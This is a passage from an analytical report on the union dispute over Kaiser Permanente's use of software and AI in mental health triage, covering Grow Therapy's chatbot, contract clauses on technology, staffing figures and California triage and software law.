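Grow Therapy is the only company named in the complaint that clearly has a chatbot for patients. It launched the chatbot, called "coach", in April 2026 after a testing phase that began in December 2025 (Grow Therapy, 2026). Patients can use it between therapy sessions to talk through a difficult situation, practise techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, or list things to raise with their therapist.

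Grow does not intend coach to diagnose or treat anyone. If the software detects a safety concern, it pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and alerts the therapist. Nobody at Grow monitors the conversations as they happen. Therapists can read them afterwards unless the patient has chosen a private mode. They can also turn coach off for individual patients.

In *Responsible AI in mental health*, a white paper for the company, Ramotar, Scult and colleagues (2026) reported that nearly 80,000 people had used coach in its first five months. They wrote that the language of the conversations suggested most ended with the client feeling better, but called this an early signal and not clinical proof.

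Kaiser members can't use coach. Grow Therapy excludes minors, clients with Kaiser insurance and anyone living in Illinois, Maine or Nevada, according to *Coach*, its guide for therapists. From early August 2026, Kaiser members could have a limited version of the app that lets them manage appointments and message their therapist but doesn't include coach, according to the company's patient guide, *Use coach in the iOS mobile app*.

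Kaiser is the only insurer named in either guide. Ramotar and colleagues mention that several states have moved to restrict chatbots in mental health care, which probably explains why three states are excluded. Grow gives no reason for excluding Kaiser's members. Kaiser may have refused the tool, or the two companies may not have agreed on terms. The guides also don't specify whether any Kaiser members had access during testing.

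Kaiser sends patients to a company that uses a chatbot, as the experts feared, but those patients see a human therapist and the company withholds the chatbot from them. This exclusion weakens the experts' claim in the case where it seemed most likely to be true. In *Grow Therapy* (2024), Kaiser Permanente told members about the partnership and promised appointments with a therapist within two days.

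Kaiser's patients at Grow may still receive AI-written text. If patient and therapist both agree, Grow transcribes their sessions and uses AI to fill in parts of the clinical note, which the therapist checks. Grow says in *Grow AI Summarization* that since 4 August 2026 it has also sent patients an automatic recap 15 to 20 minutes after the session, with a notice that the therapist has not reviewed it. Three months earlier, Ramotar and colleagues had described these summaries as something therapists "can review and share with clients".

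Grow doesn't send patients a recap if the session involved a crisis or another sensitive subject, and therapists can opt individual patients out. Grow's guide lists no exception for Kaiser members. Patients can't converse with the recap, so it isn't a chatbot, but a mistake in it would reach them before the therapist could correct it.

### Chatbots that book appointments

Kaiser does use conversational AI elsewhere, for a different purpose. Its Washington region has a program that asks patients follow-up questions about a medical problem and helps them choose where to get care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Kaiser Permanente is using AI to meet patients’ needs faster*. Since October 2024, patients in Southern California have been able to type what they need in their own words into an AI tool that helps them book an appointment, according to Permanente Medicine's *AI-powered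 patient portal enhances access, safety, and patient satisfaction*.

These tools are more relevant to triage than to therapy, and the striking therapists do not work in either region. The Northern California E-Visit is not a chatbot even in this looser sense, because it accepts only multiple-choice answers.

A closer example is Rogers Behavioral Health, a Wisconsin-based mental health provider that uses an AI intake chatbot from the company Limbic. Erin Quinlan, who works at its Madison facility, told Romeo that many patients had been placed in the wrong type of care since Rogers began using Limbic's products, including a person at severe risk of suicide who was put in outpatient treatment. Rogers replied that only licensed clinicians make placement decisions. Workers at another Rogers facility voted to join NUHW in April 2026, so the union has its own reasons to worry about chatbots, but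 Quinlan's account is not evidence about Kaiser.

### Where Kaiser sends patients

Most of the documented referrals are to people. Even in the union's own tests of the E-Visit, three of the four results were offers of a human therapist. NUHW has not published a screenshot, a patient's account or a contract that shows Kaiser directing anyone to a chatbot for therapy. The union has much stronger evidence for its wider complaint that Kaiser sends patients away from its own therapists.

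Figueroa may still be right about the direction Kaiser is taking. A health plan can offer a cheaper product first even if it isn't as good as human psychotherapy, as the therapists' complaints about Meru illustrate. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR (2026) that no AI product could replace human psychotherapy, but a plan could still use one this way.

Kaiser could let its members use Grow's coach without contradicting its public statements. It denies that AI makes clinical decisions, and its regional head of human resources, Lionel Sims, told NPR (2026) that its use of AI "does not replace clinical expertise". Grow likewise says that coach does not diagnose anyone or replace a therapist.

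## Contract language, layoffs and staffing numbers

NUHW wanted a commitment about technology in the new Northern California contract because a labour contract would bind Kaiser for years, while Kaiser can change its public statements about AI at any time. Kaiser had already agreed to such a commitment with the same union in Southern California.

### The Southern California clause

NUHW members in Southern California ratified a four-year contract in May 2025, after nearly seven months on strike, according to de Marco's *Kaiser mental health workers return after historic strike, citing gains and gaps* (2025). In a fact sheet for the July 2026 San Francisco hearing, NUHW (2026) quoted the contract's clause on new technologies, including AI. Under the clause, their use "is not to replace but to assist bargaining unit employees" (the workers the union represents) in giving patients safe and effective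 care.

The union leaves the start of the sentence out of its quotation and summarizes the missing words in different ways. Its fact sheet refers to the "use" of new technologies, but its March strike notice refers to their "intention". Wording about use comes closer to a rule for Kaiser's conduct than wording about intention, which only describes Kaiser's purpose. Neither is as strong as a promise not to lay anyone off because of technology.

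The clause would still have some force. If Kaiser dismissed therapists in Southern California and announced that a chatbot could do their work, NUHW could file a grievance, a formal complaint that an employer has broken the contract, and then argue before an arbitrator that the dismissals violated the clause. But Kaiser could reply that it had meant the software to assist therapists and was cutting jobs for another reason, such as a budget shortfall. The quoted wording doesn't set a minimum number of therapists, require Kaiser to consult the union before buying software, or stop it from sending patients to human therapists at outside companies.

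The clause also protects jobs more clearly than tasks. A therapist whom Kaiser moves out of triage still has a job, so Kaiser could argue that nothing has replaced her. Clerks in Southern California were already screening callers with scoring software when Kaiser signed the contract, and Kaiser presumably saw no conflict between that practice and the contract. In Northern California, unlicensed staff read from a script, so a clause about technology might not apply to their calls at all. The clause would therefore probably not have reversed the triage changes that led to the March strike.

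### Kaiser's refusal in Northern California

NUHW says Kaiser rejected the same wording in Northern California. When therapists on the bargaining committee asked whether this meant layoffs were coming, managers answered that they wanted "flexibility", according to the union. In KQED's *Will AI Replace Your Therapist?*, several union representatives said managers had told them they did not "intend" to lay off therapists because of the technology, but would not put this in the contract.

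Only the union has described these conversations, but Kaiser has openly defended its position. Kaiser Permanente argued in an April message to staff, *Bargaining continues with key proposals on the table* (2026), that laws, technology and the science of mental health all change. It said it was "not prudent or productive" to accept language that would limit its ability to adapt.

This is a reasonable argument against a detailed ban, since nobody knows what the software will be able to do by the end of a four-year contract, but it is weaker against a general statement Kaiser had already signed elsewhere. Kaiser has not publicly explained why the two regions should differ. It may have accepted the clause in the south to end a long strike.

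Kaiser may also have been resisting a stronger demand. Health reporter April Dembosky told KQED listeners that the therapists wanted contract language under which Kaiser would use new AI tools only to assist them, not replace them. That would commit Kaiser to a course of action, whatever its intentions. NUHW made a new proposal on technology in late March, but neither side appears to have published the text.

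Kaiser said its own proposal would commit it to bargain over changes to work, according to Government Technology. That could help therapists more than a statement of intention if it gave them a say before changes took effect. But federal law already requires employers to bargain over significant changes to working conditions, and NUHW alleges that Kaiser ignored this duty when it changed triage.

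### Layoffs, outside referrals and "sole discretion"

Kaiser's other proposals could affect therapists' jobs more than the technology clause. This table sets them against the rules in the expired contract, as described by the two sides:

| Subject | Expired contract | Kaiser's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside therapists | Using them to meet waiting-time standards "will NOT result in the elimination" of Kaiser's clinicians | Using them may result in the elimination of Kaiser's clinicians, with severance terms for those laid off |
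| Model of care | Kaiser has to work with therapists on improvements, according to NUHW | Kaiser has "sole discretion" to set or change it |
| New and returning patients | A fixed ratio | No fixed ratio |
| Time away from appointments | 20% | Still 20%, but meetings and training no longer add to it |

The quoted sentence about outside therapists protects Kaiser's employees more firmly than the Southern California technology clause does, because it concerns what happens to jobs rather than what Kaiser intends. If Kaiser removes that sentence, it could lay off therapists and send their patients to Two Chairs or Grow Therapy without using any AI.

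Kaiser told staff in March that NUHW was basing its layoff claims on assumptions about the new proposals and on language that had been in its contracts "for decades." Kaiser did not specify which language it meant, and outsiders can't compare the drafts. The severance terms could be decades old even if the change from "will not" to "may" is new. Kaiser told KQED that it did not plan to eliminate therapists' jobs.

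Kaiser says it needs the changes because of a therapist shortage. With demand growing faster than the supply of new clinicians, it argues, it must combine its own staff with outside providers and adjust the balance as patients' needs change. Kaiser Permanente (2026) wrote in early March that it wanted to use its external network "without constraint". An employer short of therapists has little reason to dismiss the ones it has, which supports Kaiser's denial. But the new wording would still apply if the shortage eased during a four-year contract or outside therapists became cheaper.

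The proposal on the model of care would let Kaiser "determine or modify the behavioral health operating and clinical models of care". NUHW argues that this would make therapists give up the clinical authority they need to comply with professional standards and state law. That probably overstates the effect on an individual session, since a contract cannot release a licensed therapist from her legal duties. But the wording could easily cover who screens new patients or how many sessions a programme offers. Kaiser could then argue that the union had agreed in advance to changes like the one Kaiser made to triage in 2024.

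KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health care* (2026) reported that Kaiser's latest proposal would also let it refer more patients to AI-based therapy platforms. NUHW's fact sheet quotes no wording about such platforms, so Kaiser would more likely gain this power indirectly, through its control over the model of care and the lack of any limit on technology. According to Government Technology, Kaiser already offers members at least one mental health app with an AI chatbot. The proposals as described would give the union little basis for objecting if Kaiser went further and sent patients to a chatbot for treatment.

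### Appointment ratios and time between patients

The ratio of new to returning patients reserves part of a therapist's calendar for people already in treatment. Without it, Kaiser could use more of that time for first appointments, so new patients might be seen sooner but existing patients could wait longer between sessions. NUHW wants to keep the ratio to prevent those longer waits.

Kaiser says it has solved its earlier problems with follow-up care and that regulators now oversee this adequately. It also argues that patients differ in how much individual therapy they need, and that several of its programmes get good results without a ratio. These arguments plausibly support varying the ratio from clinic to clinic, but they are less convincing as a reason to have no minimum, because Kaiser acknowledged in its 2023 settlement with the state that a lack of clinical staff had caused excessive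 waits for individual therapy.

The other rule concerns what Kaiser calls indirect patient care, such as writing notes and answering messages. During the ten-week strike in 2022, Kaiser offered to set aside 18% of therapists' time for this work, according to Kaiser Permanente's *KP-NUHW Bargaining*. Kaiser described the offer as a 20% increase, which implies that therapists had 15% before. They now have 20%. Kaiser proposes to keep that figure but change how it calculates the hours, arguing that department meetings, unlike therapy, don't create paperwork.

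If the 20% for indirect care currently applies to all of a therapist's working hours, someone who works 40 hours a week gets eight hours. If Kaiser excluded three hours of meetings and training, she would get 20% of 37 hours, or 7.4 hours, which is 36 minutes less a week. Kaiser acknowledges that most therapists would lose a little time and says it needs that time for appointments.

In People's World's *Kaiser mental health therapists strike to uphold patient care* (2026), Emma Olsen, a psychologist at Kaiser in Vallejo, said the proposals would make it much harder to reply to patients, keep proper records and coordinate with their other doctors. The proposals do not depend on AI, but a therapist with less time for notes has more reason to use Abridge, Kaiser's note-taking software, even if Kaiser never requires it.

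### What the staffing figures show

Kaiser has answered the claim that it is replacing therapists mainly by saying that it keeps hiring them. In addition to the 25% increase in licensed clinicians over five years, Kaiser told staff in March that it had "doubled" its mental health workforce in ten years. The same week, it told KQED that the workforce had "nearly doubled". Kaiser did not define the workforce in either statement, so the ten-year figure may include unlicensed employees.

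The growth in the union's membership makes Kaiser's five-year figure believable. Nearly 2,000 Northern California therapists were due to vote on the contract that ended the 2022 strike, according to Kaiser Permanente's *KP and NUHW reach tentative agreement* (2022). In March 2026, NUHW represented about 2,400 mental health workers there, around 20% more in less than three and a half years. This is only a rough check, because both numbers are rounded and may not cover exactly the same jobs.

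The growth is good evidence that Kaiser had not been shrinking its therapy staff. It is weaker evidence of what Kaiser would do by choice, because the settlement of the 2022 strike included a commitment to hire more therapists, as KQED reported. It also doesn't show whether staffing has kept up with patients' needs, and Kaiser says demand is "higher than ever".

Kaiser said in March that it had invested nearly $2 billion since 2020, and by July the figure was "more than $2 billion", according to KQED. The money paid for buildings, hiring, training and an expansion of the provider network, which includes the outside companies. Kaiser did not break down the total in these statements, which makes it harder to interpret. Spending on outside providers may help patients get appointments, but it is not evidence against the union's claim that Kaiser is moving work away from its own therapists.

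Kaiser's most direct evidence is that it has never had a reduction in force among its mental health clinicians in Northern California. In a reduction in force, an employer eliminates jobs and lays off the people who hold them. Moving someone to other duties or leaving a post empty after a resignation does not count.

### Nine triage clinicians and then three

Harimandir Khalsa joined a triage team of nine at Kaiser's Walnut Creek centre. She told Romeo that just over three years later she was one of three. In March she had told KQED that the team had shrunk by two-thirds. Neither report explained what had happened to the other six members.

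Therapists elsewhere have described moving to other work. People's World reports that Carolyn Staehle, a clinical social worker at Kaiser in San Francisco, used to do intake and assessment and is now a crisis therapist. She said patients who are not in crisis sometimes reach her team by mistake. Kaiser also moved Ilana Marcucci-Morris out of triage in May 2025, and she still works for Kaiser. If all six of Khalsa's former colleagues had also moved to other jobs at Kaiser, Walnut Creek would have lost two-thirds of its triage team without any layoffs or any drop in the number of clinicians Kaiser employs.

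Kaiser's figures and Khalsa's account can therefore both be true. Moving clinicians out of triage may even be beneficial, because it gives them more time to treat people. But therapists were right that Kaiser had taken work away from them, even if they kept their jobs.

Kaiser could settle much of this argument by publishing the number of full-time-equivalent licensed clinicians in triage at each medical centre for each year since 2023, and where those who left went. Walnut Creek is only one team, and the decline may have been smaller elsewhere. To show what replaced the clinicians, Kaiser would also need to publish how many new patients first reached a licensed clinician, a telephone representative or the E-Visit. If most reached a representative, lower-paid staff had taken over more of the work than software had.

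Assessing the fear of outsourcing requires knowing how many therapy sessions Kaiser's own staff and outside companies provide each year. Headcount is not enough, because Kaiser's workforce could grow by 25% while the number of outside sessions tripled.

### The agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions

Kaiser did agree to terms on AI with another labor group, the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 Kaiser nurses, technicians and other staff. Negotiators for the two sides settled the terms in August 2025. The terms stayed in place through two strikes and the collapse of national pay talks, and in March 2026 the parties added them to each local union's contract. By mid-April, Alliance members had ratified 52 contracts, according to Kaiser Permanente (2026).

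*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how the two sides reached the terms. The three researchers observed the group that negotiated them, including the union side's private discussions but not management's. They are sympathetic to the result and not entirely detached from it. Kochan, an MIT professor, had recommended a similar approach to both sides before bargaining began, and Kaiser and the Alliance could comment on a draft of the report.

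The agreement creates a national task force with five members from labour and five from management. Kaiser is to tell the task force about planned technology and discuss how to introduce it. Each local union is also entitled to know about any new AI Kaiser will use to monitor productivity or performance. *AI and Technology* (2025), by Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, otherwise contains only a general commitment to "timely communication" about technology that affects people's work.

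The two sides argued most about timing. The unions wanted workers involved from "inception", when Kaiser is still deciding what problem it wants to solve. Managers doubted this was practical, and sometimes said the earliest realistic point was the start of implementation planning. One manager warned that such a promise could lead to many grievances, because ideas for new tools come from all over Kaiser and nobody could catch them all early. In the final text, workers' input "may include" identifying problems and designing solutions, and there is no fixed notice period for Kaiser.

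Workers' role is mainly to make recommendations. The task force cannot block a tool, and it normally considers only technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's regional markets. It would have to agree to take up a change to triage that affected only Northern California. The agreement still preserves the unions' right to bargain locally, and it calls for more than 3,500 existing teams of workers and managers to suggest uses for AI. Kochan and colleagues concluded that the opening statement of values does not create "clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails".

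The researchers also recorded that union negotiators wanted staff to be able to override an AI recommendation. Managers replied several times that the law already requires licensed providers to make their own decisions. That requirement doesn't help patients in triage whose only contact is an unlicensed telephone representative, or who fill in the E-Visit alone. The unions also asked for a list of the AI tools Kaiser was using, and managers said that compiling one might not be feasible. The researchers attributed this partly to different parts of Kaiser making their own decisions and purchases.

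The Alliance already had job protection, so it could accept fairly weak AI terms, and the negotiators spent little time on job losses. A separate agreement from the early years of its partnership with Kaiser protects its members against layoffs caused by restructuring or new technology.

This weakens the comparison Kaiser made when it offered NUHW a committee of managers, clinicians and union representatives to make recommendations on the use of AI in mental health care. Kaiser Permanente (2026) told staff in June that the committee was comparable to those it had negotiated with other unions, and that NUHW had rejected it "outright". In August, Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026) noted that the MIT report had called the Alliance deal a "landmark agreement". But while Kaiser was offering NUHW a similar committee, it was also trying to remove the contract's limit on eliminating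 jobs.

NUHW called the proposed committee powerless because Kaiser could ignore its recommendations and veto the union's choice of members. The Alliance's task force cannot impose its recommendations on Kaiser either, but its published terms do not give Kaiser a veto over members. If NUHW is right about the veto, the committee it was offered would be weaker than the task force. It might still have been useful to the therapists, who have had trouble getting basic information about Abridge and the E-Visit.

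### The labour board charge and the failed mediation

NUHW's charge over the triage change had no publicly reported outcome by early December 2026. The union's announcements do not include a case number or filing date. The National Labor Relations Board might still be investigating, or it might have paused the case while the parties used their contract's grievance procedure. The union could also have withdrawn the charge.

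The filing date matters because federal law generally gives a union six months to file after it learns of a change. Kaiser put unlicensed staff on the telephone line in January 2024. If NUHW waited until the contract talks, it might have to rely on later steps, such as the transfer of returning patients' calls in February 2025. If the union won, the Board could order Kaiser to bargain and, typically, to restore the old arrangement at the union's request. A win could therefore do more to bring back licensed triage than the Southern California clause.

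The contract talks made little progress after the strike. By early June the two sides had met 34 times and agreed to bring in a mediator, who helps the parties negotiate but cannot impose a settlement. According to Kaiser Permanente's *An update on contract negotiations* (2026), Kaiser wanted to start quickly and accused NUHW's leaders of "stalling" when they said they were unavailable until August. Kaiser was offering raises of 17.5% over four years, less than the 21.5% the Alliance unions had accepted. It refused to backdate the raises to the end of the old contract, so the therapists lost money with each month of delay.

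Mediation from 11 to 14 August produced no progress, according to NUHW's *Following Special Hearing, San Francisco Becomes First City to Pass Resolution* (2026). On 1 September, the day San Francisco's supervisors passed that resolution against Kaiser's proposals, the union said no further mediation was scheduled. Its members had authorised a three-day strike but not set a date. There were no reports of an agreement or a second strike by early December, 14 months after the contract expired.

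An employer must generally keep most terms of an expired contract in place while negotiations continue, probably including the ratio of new to returning patients and the limit on eliminating jobs. If talks reach a genuine deadlock, which labour law calls an impasse, the employer may usually put its final offer into effect without the union's consent. In messages in June and July, Kaiser described the talks as at a "standstill" but did not declare an impasse.

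## California law and the official investigations

NUHW's complaints to the DMHC rest mainly on two sections of California's Health and Safety Code. Section 1367.03 sets time limits for care and restricts who may triage a member who asks for it. Section 1367.01(k), added by Senate Bill 1120, limits what software may do when a health plan decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. Both sections are part of the Knox-Keene Act, under which the DMHC licenses and regulates health plans.

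The triage rule applies whatever technology a plan uses, and the software rule covers ordinary algorithms as well as AI. Kaiser could therefore be breaking the law even if it is right that its screening tools are not AI. The legal dispute is about what Kaiser's staff and software do with patients' answers.

### The triage rule and the telephone script

Section 1367.03 requires a health plan to provide triage or screening by telephone 24 hours a day, seven days a week. It defines triage as an "assessment of an enrollee's health concerns and symptoms" to determine how urgently the person needs care. The assessment must involve communication with a doctor, a registered nurse or another qualified health professional trained in triage. A member should not have to wait more than 30 minutes to speak to one.

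The section also restricts unlicensed staff who answer calls. As the National Union of Healthcare Workers emphasised in its July 2025 complaint, these staff may ask questions on behalf of a licensed colleague so that the caller can be passed on to licensed staff. But they may not "under any circumstances" use the answers to assess or advise callers, make decisions about their condition, or "determine when an enrollee needs to be seen by a licensed medical professional".

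Kaiser's telephone representatives ask about symptoms and then send callers down different routes, some of which are easier to defend than others:

| What the representative does | Argument that it is lawful | Argument that it is unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers a caller who reports thoughts of self-harm or violence | The law allows questions that lead to a licensed colleague | Little, since a clinician makes the assessment |
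| Books an urgent appointment | The caller may have asked for one | "Feeling worse" is an answer about the caller's condition, and it determines how soon a clinician sees them |
| Books a routine appointment | Anyone who asks is due one within 10 business days | The representative relies on the caller's answers to treat the request as non-urgent |
| Sends the caller to an outside company or to ADAPT | The caller will still see a therapist | These routes are for mild to moderate symptoms, so someone has to judge severity |

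Kaiser could argue that booking an appointment with a therapist counts as passing a caller on to licensed staff, which the law allows. It could add that the clerks make no judgement, because Kaiser decided in advance what each answer would lead to. Kaiser has not published a legal defence in these terms, but the argument fits its description of the clerks' role as "strictly administrative".

The union's reading fits the wording better. The law restricts how unlicensed staff use the answers and makes no exception for staff who follow a script. If a script were enough, any plan could avoid the restriction by writing down its triage rules and giving them to a clerk. Booking an appointment also involves choosing a time, and the law specifically bars unlicensed staff from deciding how soon someone needs to be seen.

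A related rule requires a clinical judgment before a plan can exceed the usual limits on waiting for an appointment. According to the California Department of Managed Health Care's *Technical Assistance Guide* (2025), a checklist for the department's investigators, a licensed provider or a triage professional must have determined that the longer wait will not harm the patient and noted this in the record. Kaiser doesn't need such a note for a non-urgent appointment within 10 business days, but someone first has to establish that the request is not urgent.

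Kaiser has a stronger case for callers who only want to book an appointment. The law requires a health plan to make triage available, but the passages the union quotes do not clearly require the plan to triage everyone who calls. A clerk who offered the next available appointment without asking about symptoms would probably not be using a caller's answers to assess them. Kaiser's representatives, however, do ask about symptoms, and the answers change what happens next.

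Dropping the question about self-harm would be a bad way for Kaiser to comply, because that question is how callers in danger reach a clinician. Kaiser could instead keep the questions and have a licensed clinician decide how to respond to the answers. That would cost more, but much less than having clinicians handle every call from start to finish. This arrangement might still not meet the legal definition of triage if the clinician never communicated with the caller.

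NUHW also argues that Kaiser breaks the laws requiring equal treatment of mental and physical illness. Kaiser members with physical symptoms can call an advice nurse. In its July 2025 complaint, the union also notes that Kaiser requires a "Qualified Medical Professional" to screen emergency department patients, including those with mental health problems. The advice nurse is the better comparison because emergency departments have their own legal rules about screening. To decide the point, the DMHC would need to know whether people who call Kaiser to book an ordinary medical appointment also speak to a clerk first.

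### The triage rule and the E-Visit

The triage rule is harder to apply to the E-Visit because the restriction on using answers applies to "an unlicensed staff person handling enrollee calls", and the E-Visit involves neither a call nor a staff member. The National Union of Healthcare Workers therefore has to rely more on the definition of triage. Under that definition, an automatic recommendation cannot count as triage, however accurate, because the patient has not communicated with a qualified professional.

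On this view, Kaiser has postponed triage until the first appointment, which may be two weeks away. The union adds that Kaiser members who accept an app or a class may never be triaged.

Kaiser can reply that the law requires triage by telephone and that the E-Visit is optional, since patients can call instead. This defence depends on the telephone service being lawful, so it would be weaker if the DMHC ruled against that service.

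The law's restriction on unlicensed staff also doesn't cover software, because a program isn't a staff member. A clerk who used a caller's answers to decide that she could wait 10 days would violate the restriction, but a program that did the same would not. NUHW needs the software rule to close that gap.

### The software rule and utilization review

The software rule applies when a plan uses "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" for utilization review or management based on medical necessity. The tool must not "supplant health care provider decision-making," harm a member directly or indirectly, or deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another competent licensed professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the provider's recommendation and the patient's circumstances.

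The law defines AI as a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A trained model fits this definition. A program that adds up scores and applies a fixed threshold arguably does not, but it is an algorithm, so the rule could still apply to it.

Kaiser's July denial about medical necessity covered only AI, so it leaves open whether some other kind of algorithm makes that decision.

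Kaiser's best defence is that the E-Visit does not perform utilization review. In ordinary utilization review, a therapist might ask a plan to approve a stay in a residential programme, and the plan would review the patient's records and approve or refuse it. Section 1367.01 describes this process as a review of "requests by providers". When a member opens the E-Visit, no provider has requested anything and the member has not asked for a particular treatment, so it is hard to identify what Kaiser has denied.

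NUHW answers that members cannot get covered therapy without a referral from Kaiser. If software controls the referral, it controls access to the benefit, whether or not Kaiser calls the process utilization review.

In a separate investigation of UnitedHealthcare of California, the California Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) took a position that helps the union. Its *Behavioral Health Investigation Report*, dated 2025 but issued in January 2026, states that a request for utilization review of mental health care may come from the patient. The report cites section 1374.721, part of the state's mental health parity law, not the software rule. Under the department's guide, investigators also check whether plans have a process for identifying and reviewing such requests from members. The lack of a request from a provider may therefore not be enough to protect Kaiser.

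The union would still have to show that the E-Visit decides what care is medically necessary. The union's four test runs support this to different degrees. The tester with the most severe symptoms was offered a Kaiser therapist, which looks more like an approval than a denial. The testers with mild and moderate symptoms were offered Meru Health or no appointment, so the program narrowed their choices.

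The run with the lowest scores comes closest to a denial, because the program directed someone who had asked for care to Kaiser's self-care apps, which are not part of its insurance benefits. But that person seemed to need therapy least and could still contact the clinic.

### Whether offering a referral is a clinical decision

Both rules raise the question of whether offering someone a referral is a clinical decision. Kaiser can argue that patients are free to choose something else and that a therapist will assess them at the first appointment. A recommendation that anyone can decline is also less restrictive than a refusal to pay for treatment.

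The union's best answer is that the program chooses which options patients see, so they can choose freely only among those.

An offer of care requires more clinical judgement when the options differ more. Choosing between two therapists who provide similar treatment is mostly scheduling, but choosing between an app and therapy means deciding how much care a person's symptoms call for. That is a clinical decision even when it is based on a questionnaire. By this reasoning, some of the E-Visit's recommendations are clinical decisions, even if the patient can decline them. It is less clear whether they are also decisions about medical necessity in the legal sense.

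The answer affects patients' right to appeal. If a plan formally denies treatment as medically unnecessary, the patient can file a grievance and then ask for an independent medical review, in which outside experts can overrule the plan. In its investigation of UnitedHealthcare, the California Department of Managed Health Care found that these reviews had overturned 76% of behavioral health denials. The figure comes from another insurer and covers only cases that reached review, but it shows how valuable an appeal can be. A member whom the E-Visit directs to an app has not received a denial and may not realize there is anything to appeal.

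If the E-Visit decides the level of care, it may also be using the wrong criteria. California requires plans to make those decisions with criteria from non-profit professional associations, such as LOCUS for mental health and the ASAM criteria for addiction. The National Union of Healthcare Workers contrasts these multidimensional assessments with the E-Visit's two symptom scores. Kaiser could use the scores to suggest a first appointment without breaking this rule, but it could not use them in place of the required criteria to decide what treatment to cover.

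### The licensing laws

NUHW also alleges that Kaiser's telephone staff and E-Visit practise psychology, social work, counselling and family therapy without a licence. The Business and Professions Code includes assessment in its definitions of several of these professions. For professional counsellors, assessment includes "selecting, administering, scoring, and interpreting tests", which resembles what the E-Visit does with patients' answers.

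This argument is weaker than the one based on the triage rule. The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 are designed for patients to fill in themselves, and adding up the points takes no clinical training. Using the totals to choose treatment more plausibly breaks the law. The counselling law also describes assessment as a way of setting goals for counselling, and neither the E-Visit nor the telephone script is meant to set such goals.

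Divided oversight also creates a practical difficulty, because the DMHC enforces the laws on health plans while separate state boards license therapists. The union sent copies of its 2026 complaint to the attorney general, legislators and CalPERS, which buys health coverage for public employees, but listed no licensing board as a recipient.

### How the DMHC treated UnitedHealthcare's call script

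The DMHC has not published a decision on whether Kaiser's telephone system complies with the triage rule. Its report on UnitedHealthcare of California gives some indication of how it reads the rule, because that plan also had unlicensed staff working from a script.

UnitedHealthcare had delegated mental health care to a sister company, U.S. Behavioral Health Plan, California. The company's policy was called "Call Triage and Disposition by Non-licensed Staff, Normal Business Hours". According to the California Department of Managed Health Care, unlicensed staff triaged calls based on callers' answers to scripted questions. They transferred some callers to licensed "care advocates" and handled others themselves. For routine care, they could give out therapists' names and issue a referral or authorisation.

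The department found 11 violations, but none under the rule on who may perform triage. It concentrated on whether callers got help. For instance, it reviewed 14 repeat calls from people seeking a provider or an appointment, and in eight of them the company could not show that it had offered an appointment or a referral within the legal time limits. It criticised staff for failing to do this consistently "as described in" the script policy. It therefore used the policy as a standard for judging the calls and did not question whether the policy was lawful.

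The department had an obvious opportunity to raise the issue in one case. A parent called about a daughter who had attempted suicide three times and was about to be discharged from residential treatment, and the representative told the parent to call back during business hours. The department cited this response under a different part of section 1367.03, which requires customer service staff to be knowledgeable and competent.

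This would weaken NUHW's case if the department considers scripted triage by unlicensed staff acceptable. But the department does not say so in its report, and a regulator can leave an issue out for many reasons. The investigation covered June 2022 to May 2024, before the union's complaints, and much of it dealt with people looking for an outside provider. Kaiser's representatives, by contrast, book patients into urgent or routine appointments with Kaiser's own clinicians. The department's description of the UnitedHealthcare script also does not show whether staff used symptoms to decide how soon a caller should be seen.

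The California Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) does enforce other duties related to triage. Its *Behavioral Health Investigation Report* (2025) on Balance by CCHP, another health plan, faulted the plan for having no process to monitor how well its mental health triage worked. Even if the DMHC accepted Kaiser's script in principle, it could still ask Kaiser to show that it tracks the mistakes the script causes.

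The department also expects some plans to automate utilization review. Under its guide, investigators check whether reports on automated decisions show "appropriate" results and whether reviewers have the right licences. This suggests that automation is not unlawful in itself, which is consistent with a software rule that sets conditions for such tools instead of banning them.

### The DMHC's survey of Kaiser and the open complaints

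The DMHC's February 2025 survey criticised Kaiser's oversight of suicide screening. It came out before either of the union's complaints about Northern California. The survey also noted that patients with a documented suicide risk must promptly get care that matches that risk.

The finding on oversight gives the department another way to address the union's complaints. California requires plans to review the quality of their care continuously and correct problems. If Kaiser is failing to identify patients at risk of suicide, it may be violating this requirement whether or not a clerk's questions count as triage or the E-Visit counts as utilization review. The E-Visit's lack of a question about suicidal thoughts and the telephone script's five-day limit would be relevant. The department would still need to show that these tools fall short.

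The DMHC was investigating the telephone complaint by March 2026. In July, the union described the practices in that complaint as "still unaddressed". The department confirmed to CalMatters that it was also investigating the E-Visit complaint, but said the details were confidential. It said no union had previously filed a complaint against a health plan over the alleged use of algorithms and AI in behavioral health care.

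No finding on either of the Northern California complaints had been publicly reported by early December 2026. An open investigation does not show that Kaiser did anything wrong, and the delay does not necessarily mean that the department doubts the union's case. The UnitedHealthcare investigation took almost 17 months from the first notice to the report, which then went to the department's enforcement office to consider penalties.

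The DMHC should be able to find out much more than the union has. In the UnitedHealthcare case, it examined internal policies, listened to recorded calls and interviewed managers. It could use the same methods at Kaiser to establish what rule the E-Visit applies, whether a clinician reviews its recommendations, and how often telephone representatives book routine appointments for people who turn out to need urgent care.

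NUHW wants the department to order an end to both practices and impose larger penalties because of Kaiser's record. Kaiser's 2023 settlement already requires it to send the state quarterly progress reports.

### The complaint to the US Department of Labor

The union addressed its E-Visit complaint to both the DMHC and the US Department of Labor, which had reached its own settlement with Kaiser five months earlier.

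In its complaint, the National Union of Healthcare Workers asks for an order to stop Kaiser from violating "state and federal laws", but the section on the applicable law cites only California law. The union mentions the federal settlement as a reason for higher penalties but does not argue that the E-Visit breaches that settlement.

The settlement's ban on relying solely on a behavioral health index score may support a stronger argument, because the E-Visit appears to base its recommendations on symptom scores alone. However, it uses different scores, and no provider is involved when it makes a recommendation. The Labor Department would have to decide whether the settlement's terms cover the E-Visit. CalMatters' report on the complaint included a response only from the state regulator.

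### The state's 2025 audit and timely access

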